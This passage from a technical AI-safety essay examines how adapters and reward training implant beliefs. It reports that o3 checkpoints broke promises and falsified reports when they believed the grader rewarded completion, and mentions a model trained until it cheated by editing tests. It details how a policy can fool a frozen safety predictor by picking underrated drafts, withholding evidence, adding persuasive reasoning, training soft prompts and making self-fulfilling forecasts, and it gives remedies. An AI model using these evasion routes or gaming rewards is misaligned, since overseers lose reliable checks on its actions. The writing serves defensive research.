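- *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that the amount an adapter can memorize is limited and grows with its rank.

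Together, these results suggest that an adapter can more easily change how a model uses its existing knowledge than add new knowledge, though none of these studies tests this directly.

A small adapter may change a model's behaviour by using what the model has already learned. If a model already has an internal direction for a malicious character, or for the idea that an answer should be long, its later layers can already turn that direction into many different sentences, so one small shift along it changes them all. The model has nothing comparable for a new fact about a fictional city, so the adapter has to learn each association from the examples that mention it. The 13-parameter result on maths fits this explanation, since the model could already solve most of the problems. So does an experiment by Askin and colleagues on a small model trained from scratch, where misalignment spread more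 widely from tasks the model had already learned well.

On this account, the model already had representations of cakes, ovens and 450°F, and training on the false cake temperature changed the connections between them more than it added new knowledge. That would also explain why claims that were already plausible to the model were easier to implant.

The inference could easily be wrong, because the studies differ in model, data and learning rate as well as in what they taught. Redirection may also require less information. Choosing between two temperatures takes one bit, while matching each of a thousand disguised names to one of 1,024 places takes 10,000 bits. Even that is far less than the roughly 6 million bits that Thinking Machines' rank-1 adapter could hold, so storage alone can't explain a failure at rank 1. A direct test would teach one model two sets of answers with the same number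 of bits, using the best learning rate for each rank. One set would rearrange facts the model knows, and the other would consist of new associations. If both sets needed the same rank and the same amount of training, the inference would be false.

### When the training uses reward

The experiments on emergent misalignment and implanted facts all used supervised training. Reward training should favour redirection even more, since it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* supports this. At the same accuracy, adapters trained by supervised learning stored about three times as much information specific to the training data as those trained with GRPO. The supervised adapters also stored most of the bits of secrets planted in the data. The GRPO adapters did not store these secrets, but they did store answers that the model often gave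 during training.

An adapter trained on reward would therefore be unlikely to learn a false fact that the model never states, though reward can make an occasional false claim common. How rank affects the breadth of such a change under reward training is unknown, because Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank only in supervised training.

Reward training can also change how much a belief affects a model's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and gave them opposite beliefs through supervised training of all the weights on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's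 leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
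| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did, so it was not simply more dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

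Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents by also implanting beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotes. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with EU law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the effect of the implanted beliefs changed little. This makes better absorption an unlikely explanation, although all the evidence on o3 comes from a single reinforcement learning run.

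In the same study, how much an adapter changed behaviour depended on the model it was added to. Højmark and colleagues used rank-32 adapters to implant beliefs about coding style in gpt-oss-120b and in a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained with reward until it learned to cheat by editing its tests. They used the same documents and training settings for both. On short Python tasks, reversing the belief about whether the grader preferred one way of building lists changed how often the original model used it by 33 percentage points on average. For the cheating model, the change was 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15 points.

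## Policies that steer a frozen predictor through its inputs

A fully frozen predictor gives the same answer to the same input, but in most agents the policy partly controls the input. If favourable answers lead to reward, training can teach the policy to supply inputs that produce them. A stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because the policy can learn by trial and error which inputs work.

The sales agent's safety check blocks any message with more than a 10% chance of misleading the buyer. Even if the developer freezes both the predictor and the limit, the policy can get a message through in four ways:

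| What the policy does | In the sales agent | Does the predictor err? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which plans to ask about | Drafts 100 messages and sends one whose risk the predictor underestimates | Yes, on that message, even if its errors average zero over all the drafts |
| Chooses the evidence | Leaves out an email in which the buyer misread the price | Its answer may be right for the evidence it received but wrong about the buyer |
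| Writes the reasoning | Adds an argument that the message is clear | Yes, if it treats the argument as independent evidence |
| Makes the prediction come true | Explains the price to the buyer first, so the message really is unlikely to mislead | No |

### Choosing which plans to ask about

Suppose a frozen predictor scores 100 equally good plans, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The policy picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error because the plans are equally good. On average, that plan's score is about 2.5 too high. The average excess is about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 3.2 with 1,000. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

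For n plans, the average overrating is

$$m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below x. It grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln n).

Searching also has a benefit if the plans differ in quality. When true quality varies with standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation σ, the top-scoring plan is better than the average plan by s²mₙ/√(s² + σ²), and the predictor overrates it by σ²mₙ/√(s² + σ²). With s = σ = 1 and 100 plans, both figures are about 1.8, so the chosen plan is better than average by only half as much as its score suggests. A developer who knows s and σ can correct for this, here by moving each score halfway back to the average, without changing which plan scores highest.

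The effect is more serious when a plan only has to pass a threshold. Suppose every draft from the sales agent really has a 40% chance of misleading the buyer, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A single draft gets a forecast below 10% about 4% of the time. If the policy can try 10 drafts, at least one passes 31% of the time, and with 100 drafts, at least one passes 98% of the time.

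These numbers assume independent errors. The predictor would make nearly the same error on 100 near-copies, so choosing among them would achieve less. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the average overrating for 100 equally good plans would fall from 2.5 to about 1.25. But reward training can find a style of message that the predictor consistently underrates, and the policy then no longer needs to search.

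A developer can choose a plan with one predictor and check it with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. The second predictor wasn't used to make the choice, so selection doesn't bias its estimate of the chosen plan. It loses this advantage if its score also affects the reward, because training will then favor plans that it overrates too.

### Exploiting a learned simulator

A world model gives the policy many more chances to find errors, because it determines every step of an imagined run. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a scene from the video game Doom. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then kept the world model fixed and trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside it. They used an evolutionary algorithm,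 which tried many sets of parameters and moved its search towards those that kept the player alive longest, so no gradient passed through the world model.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that, in some runs, stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish, which is not possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the world model's internal state, which made the model's flaws easier to find.

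To make exploitation harder, they raised the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the imagined game. The table shows average survival in time steps, with a limit of 2,100. Random play averaged 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

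The gap at the lowest temperature is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because the imagined monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they depended on how the controller moved. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one, though its real scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556. At 1.30, the imagined game was so random that the controller learned less.

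*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a formal definition. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)>J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi')>J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

where J is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The mining agent's frozen world model fits this definition, since it ranks deep trips above shallow ones when the reverse is true. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, for example when it includes every small variation on some policy. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as reality does, and cases where the model or reality gives every policy the same value.

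A policy with just two trainable parameters can raise its predicted reward while lowering its real reward. Suppose the frozen model predicts that raising the first parameter by one unit adds 1 to the reward and that changing the second has no effect. In reality, raising the first by one unit adds 0.9, and raising the second by one unit adds 0.4. If training raises the first by 0.3 and lowers the second by 1, the predicted reward rises by 0.3 but the real reward falls by 0.13. Some change of this kind exists whenever the gradients of the predicted and real rewards point in different directions.

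The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change. In this example, a policy that followed the model's slope would raise only the first number, which would also improve its real reward. The danger probably grows later in training, once the policy has made the improvements that raise both predicted and real reward.

The same paper defines a looser form of exploitability and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid it. Shorter plans are safer because errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, a 10-step run contains an error about 10% of the time, and a 100-step run about 63% of the time.

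Policies can also learn the quirks of a language model that acts as the environment. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to serve customers simulated by an existing language model. When that model ran at a temperature of 0.1, the agents earned higher rewards and learned faster. But when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the customer in tests, the agents' scores rose and then fell as training continued. The paper concludes that the agents had learned to exploit response patterns specific to one simulator, for instance by phrasing questions to get favourable replies. More varied simulated customers reduced the problem, much as extra randomness did in Doom.

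If a phrasing also worked on real customers, the simulator's response to it would be accurate, and the concern would be that the agent manipulates people. The falling scores with GPT-4.1 suggest that at least some of what the agents learned depended on flaws in the simulator.

### Penalizing uncertain or unfamiliar plans

One remedy is to make the policy pessimistic where the world model is unsure. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from fixed recordings, trains several world models and then trains the policy on a reduced reward:

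$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here r̂ is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u estimates the models' uncertainty about what follows, and λ sets how cautious the policy should be. MOReL, also from 2020, measures how much its world models' predictions differ and ends the imagined run with a large penalty if the difference exceeds a threshold. Both methods keep the world models fixed while the policy learns.

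For the mining agent, the frozen model's predictions give a deep trip a value of 9.4 and a shallow one 3, so the penalty on deep trips would have to exceed 6.4 to make the agent choose shallow ones. A penalty that large requires the models to disagree about deep caves. If they were all trained on the same recordings and generalize from shallow caves in the same way, they will all predict the same false 2% chance of lava, and the penalty will be small. Pessimism would also keep the agent out of deep caves that are safe.

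Pessimism also does not help when the predictor is equally uncertain about every plan. In the example with 100 plans, subtracting the same amount from each score does not change which plan scores highest.

A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour, like the KL penalty that kept Dreamer 4's policy close to human play, doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty. Suppose a familiar policy proposes plans on which the predictor's errors are normally distributed, with an average of zero and standard deviation σ. If a new policy's plans have a KL divergence of D from the familiar policy's, the predictor overrates them on average by at most

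$$\sigma\sqrt{2D}$$

Picking the best of 100 plans corresponds to a D of about 3.6, which gives a limit of 2.7, slightly above the actual figure of 2.5. Keeping D at 0.5 lowers the limit to 1. But if the true quality of the plans is also normally distributed, the same formula applies to it, so the penalty limits real improvement as well as false improvement.

### Correcting the predictor with real outcomes

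A developer can also test the plans that the predictor rates highest and give it the results. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in AI research in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose changes to how small language models are trained. They estimated that testing 25,600 proposals on a 486-million-parameter model would take more than a million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. Instead, a frozen GPT-6 Sol, whose prompt included the results of 100 real experiments, predicted how much each proposal would help, and these predictions supplied most of the reward.

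After 16 training steps, GPT-6 Sol could tell which of two new proposals was better 72% of the time. After 128 steps, when the policy was making different kinds of proposals, GPT-6 Sol was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Selection can explain this drop, because as the policy concentrates on changes that the predictor overrates, a high score increasingly indicates a large error. For example, the predictor expected one optimizer change to help NanoChat, one of the model families, but the change harmed it. That change grew from 30% to 79% of the training proposals for NanoChat by step 64.

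In the full method, Lin and colleagues paused training to actually run some of the policy's highest-rated proposals, then added the results to the predictor's prompt. They did this three times in the main experiments and a fourth time in the longer run. The predictor's accuracy stayed at 61% or above, and the harmful NanoChat change fell to 8% of proposals.

The two predictors judged proposals from different policies, so these accuracies aren't directly comparable. In a better test, the predictor ranked the same proposals with and without the new results. At step 96, it was right 61% of the time with them and 46% without.

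Which experiments the researchers added also mattered. All three versions in the table used 200 real experiments. The improvement is the average reduction in the target model's loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| The 100 added experiments | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The current policy's highest-rated proposals | 17.1 |
| A random sample of the current policy's proposals | 10.8 |
| More experiments like the original 100 | 14.8 |

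The top result fits the example with 100 plans, where the errors that matter are those on the highest-scoring plans. The reason a random sample of current proposals did worst is less clear. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample can miss the changes that reward is about to reinforce, or add misleading results.

With this remedy, the predictor is no longer strictly frozen. GPT-6 Sol's weights never changed, but adding results to its prompt changed its answers to the same questions. Those results were at least real measurements, so the reward couldn't directly make them more favourable. The approach is much harder to use when trying out a plan is dangerous. For example, a developer can't responsibly send every sales message to find out which ones mislead people.

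### Choosing the evidence

Suppose a purchasing agent uses a frozen predictor to estimate whether a supplier is reliable. Half of all suppliers are reliable, and these get good reviews 80% of the time, while unreliable ones get them 40% of the time. This supplier has five good reviews and five bad ones. If the predictor receives all ten, it should give a 12% chance that the supplier is reliable. If the agent's policy passes on only the five good ones, the estimate rises to 97%.

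The predictor's answer would be correct if the five reviews had been picked at random, but the policy chose them. If the policy could have found five good reviews for any supplier, they are no evidence about this one, and the right answer is 50%.

The simplest remedy is to have a fixed program, rather than the policy, select the reviews that the predictor receives. The program can pass on every review, or a random sample along with the total number. Penalizing uncertain predictions may not help, because a prediction based on five good reviews and no bad ones will probably have low uncertainty.

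Evidence can change a frozen predictor's forecasts only within limits. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence that it conditions on. They argue that some of the resulting limits can be overcome only by changing the weights. For example, if a predictor has learned only about coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, a policy that chooses which flips to show it can move its forecast probability of heads almost anywhere between 20% and 80%, but never to 95%.

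### Writing the reasoning

If the transcript still contains reasoning written by the adapted model, the base model will condition on it, so a developer who switches off the adapter and asks the base model may still get a distorted answer.

Suppose the evidence alone gives a patch a 30% chance of working, and the policy adds an argument that it works. If the predictor treats the argument as the verdict of a neutral reviewer who is right 90% of the time, its estimate rises to 79%. But if the policy would have written the same argument about any patch, the estimate should stay at 30%.

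The 79% figure would be a bad estimate of whether the patch works, though it might be a good forecast of what comes next for a model trained to predict text. Documents that argue for a conclusion usually go on to state it. Reward can produce such arguments, as it did in the therapy chatbots whose private reasoning defended harmful advice.

The developer can have the predictor answer from the raw evidence before it receives anything the policy wrote. This loses accuracy when the answer depends on written reasoning, such as a long calculation, so it may be better to let the frozen predictor write its own reasoning. The developer can also compare the predictor's answers with and without the policy's text. A large difference shows which cases need a closer look, though it doesn't prove that the text is misleading.

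### What an input can change inside a frozen transformer

Reward can also train the input directly. A soft prompt puts trainable vectors in place of some of the words in a prompt, and prefix-tuning adds such vectors at every attention layer. The model's own weights stay frozen. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what this can change. If t is an attention layer's original output at some position, v is the value vector of a one-vector prefix, and a is the share of attention that the prefix takes, the new output is

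$$t'=(1-a)\,t+a\,v$$

Suppose the layer originally gives 60% of its attention to a line reporting a failed test and 40% to the rest of the log. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%, so the ratio is still 3 to 2. The prefix can't change the relative weights this layer gives to different parts of the log, but it can reduce the influence of the whole log. If a is 0.99, the output is almost entirely v, regardless of the test results.

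*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the view that prefixes can't alter attention, reporting large changes in real models, especially with long prefixes. Both findings can be right, because a long prefix takes a larger share of the attention, and later layers receive altered inputs, which can change their attention to the original text.

Petrov and colleagues also tested prefixes on small transformers, using supervised training. When a model had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order, full fine-tuning taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix scored 0%. When pretraining had covered four tasks, including both orders, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix combined two familiar skills (sorting the numbers, then adding one to each) with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill.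 Small adapters also seem to redirect existing knowledge more easily than they add to it.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function if given the right soft prompt. This seems to contradict the claim above. In their construction, each prompt vector encodes an input to the function and its output. The layer averages these outputs, giving the most weight to those whose inputs are closest to the new input. The prompt receives nearly all of the attention, so a is close to 1. The knowledge of the function is in the prompt, and the frozen layer contributes only the averaging.

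Such a prompt may have to be very long. If the function's inputs vary in 10 dimensions and its output changes at a limited rate, the upper bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6) for n prompt vectors, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many vectors.

Freezing a predictor gives little protection if reinforcement learning can train arbitrary vectors in its input. A developer can reduce the risk by letting the policy send only text, which gives it less control over the predictor. Petrov and colleagues got 24,426 different completions from LLaMA-7B by trying each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 without searching exhaustively.

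### Useful steering

The same control over inputs can make a frozen model more useful. *AdaRefiner* (Zhang and Lu, 2023), first released as RLAdapter, combines three models to play the survival game Crafter. A small language model summarizes the situation and gives advice. GPT-4, whose weights don't change, reads this summary and suggests goals, such as building a shelter. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then acts on those goals. The small model learns through a low-rank adapter, by supervised training, and its inputs include a score for how closely the agent's recent actions matched GPT-4's suggestions.

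After 5 million steps, the system scored 28.2% on a combined measure of 22 achievements. It scored 9.6% without the small model and 13.4% without the matching score. A trained prompt-writer can evidently get much better advice from a frozen model. But a prompt-writer trained to maximize the matching score could lead GPT-4 to suggest whatever the agent was already doing. Zhang and Lu's training doesn't directly maximize that score, though, and the agent also received a separate reward from the game.

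In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses the random noise fed into a frozen robot policy. The policy had learned from human demonstrations to turn noise into movements that a person might make, and the noise determines which movement comes out. Training the network needed only the frozen policy's outputs, so no gradient had to pass through the policy.

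| Real-robot task | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The cube task took about 40 practice attempts, and the toaster task took about 80. A standard reinforcement learning method that learned from the same demonstrations never succeeded at the cube task.

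Suppose people pick up a cup by the handle 90% of the time and by the rim 10% of the time, and the frozen policy produces a rim grasp whenever the noise is above 1.28. If only the rim works with this gripper, the new network can always choose a noise value of 2. The robot still uses a grasp that a person might use, which keeps it from trying strange movements. But it now grasps the rim every time, so its movements no longer reflect how often people do. The frozen policy is still as accurate as before, since it would match the demonstrations if the noise were random.

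Steering can only choose among movements that the frozen policy can already produce, but the policy doesn't need to complete the task by itself. On nine of ten simulated tasks with fixed recordings, the frozen policy's success rate was 0%. Steering raised the rate on seven of these, in one case to 88%, and left the other two at 0%.

### Predictions that come true

An agent can also get a favourable forecast by changing the world to fit it, which is often what we want. For example, an agent might forecast that its patch will pass the tests and then legitimately make the forecast true by fixing the bug.

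An agent can do harm by steering a frozen predictor toward a harmful prediction, especially if publishing the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of the chance that it will fail this month. If the forecast is 5%, few of them withdraw their money and the true chance is 5%, but a forecast of 90% causes a rush of withdrawals that makes the true chance 90%. Either forecast is accurate once published. An agent that profits from the failure could select evidence that leads the predictor to answer 90% and then publish the answer, and a later check of the forecast's accuracy would find no error.

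Freezing the predictor prevents it from learning to favour self-fulfilling forecasts, which it could do if it kept training on the results of its own published forecasts. The "consequence-invariant" training that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant to prevent the same kind of learning. Even with a frozen predictor, though, the policy can still learn which forecasts to bring about.

The remedies for inaccurate predictions don't work here. Pessimism has no effect if the predictor is confident and right, and real outcomes would confirm the 90% forecast. The developer has to judge the outcome instead, for example by comparing the predicted risk if the agent publishes the forecast with the predicted risk if it does nothing. For the bank, these are 90% and 5%, so the agent would be causing most of the risk. A large difference can also be good. When the sales agent explains the price first, the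 chance of misleading the buyer might fall from 40% to 5%. The rule therefore has to limit the harm an agent causes, because a limit on its influence would also block the explanation.
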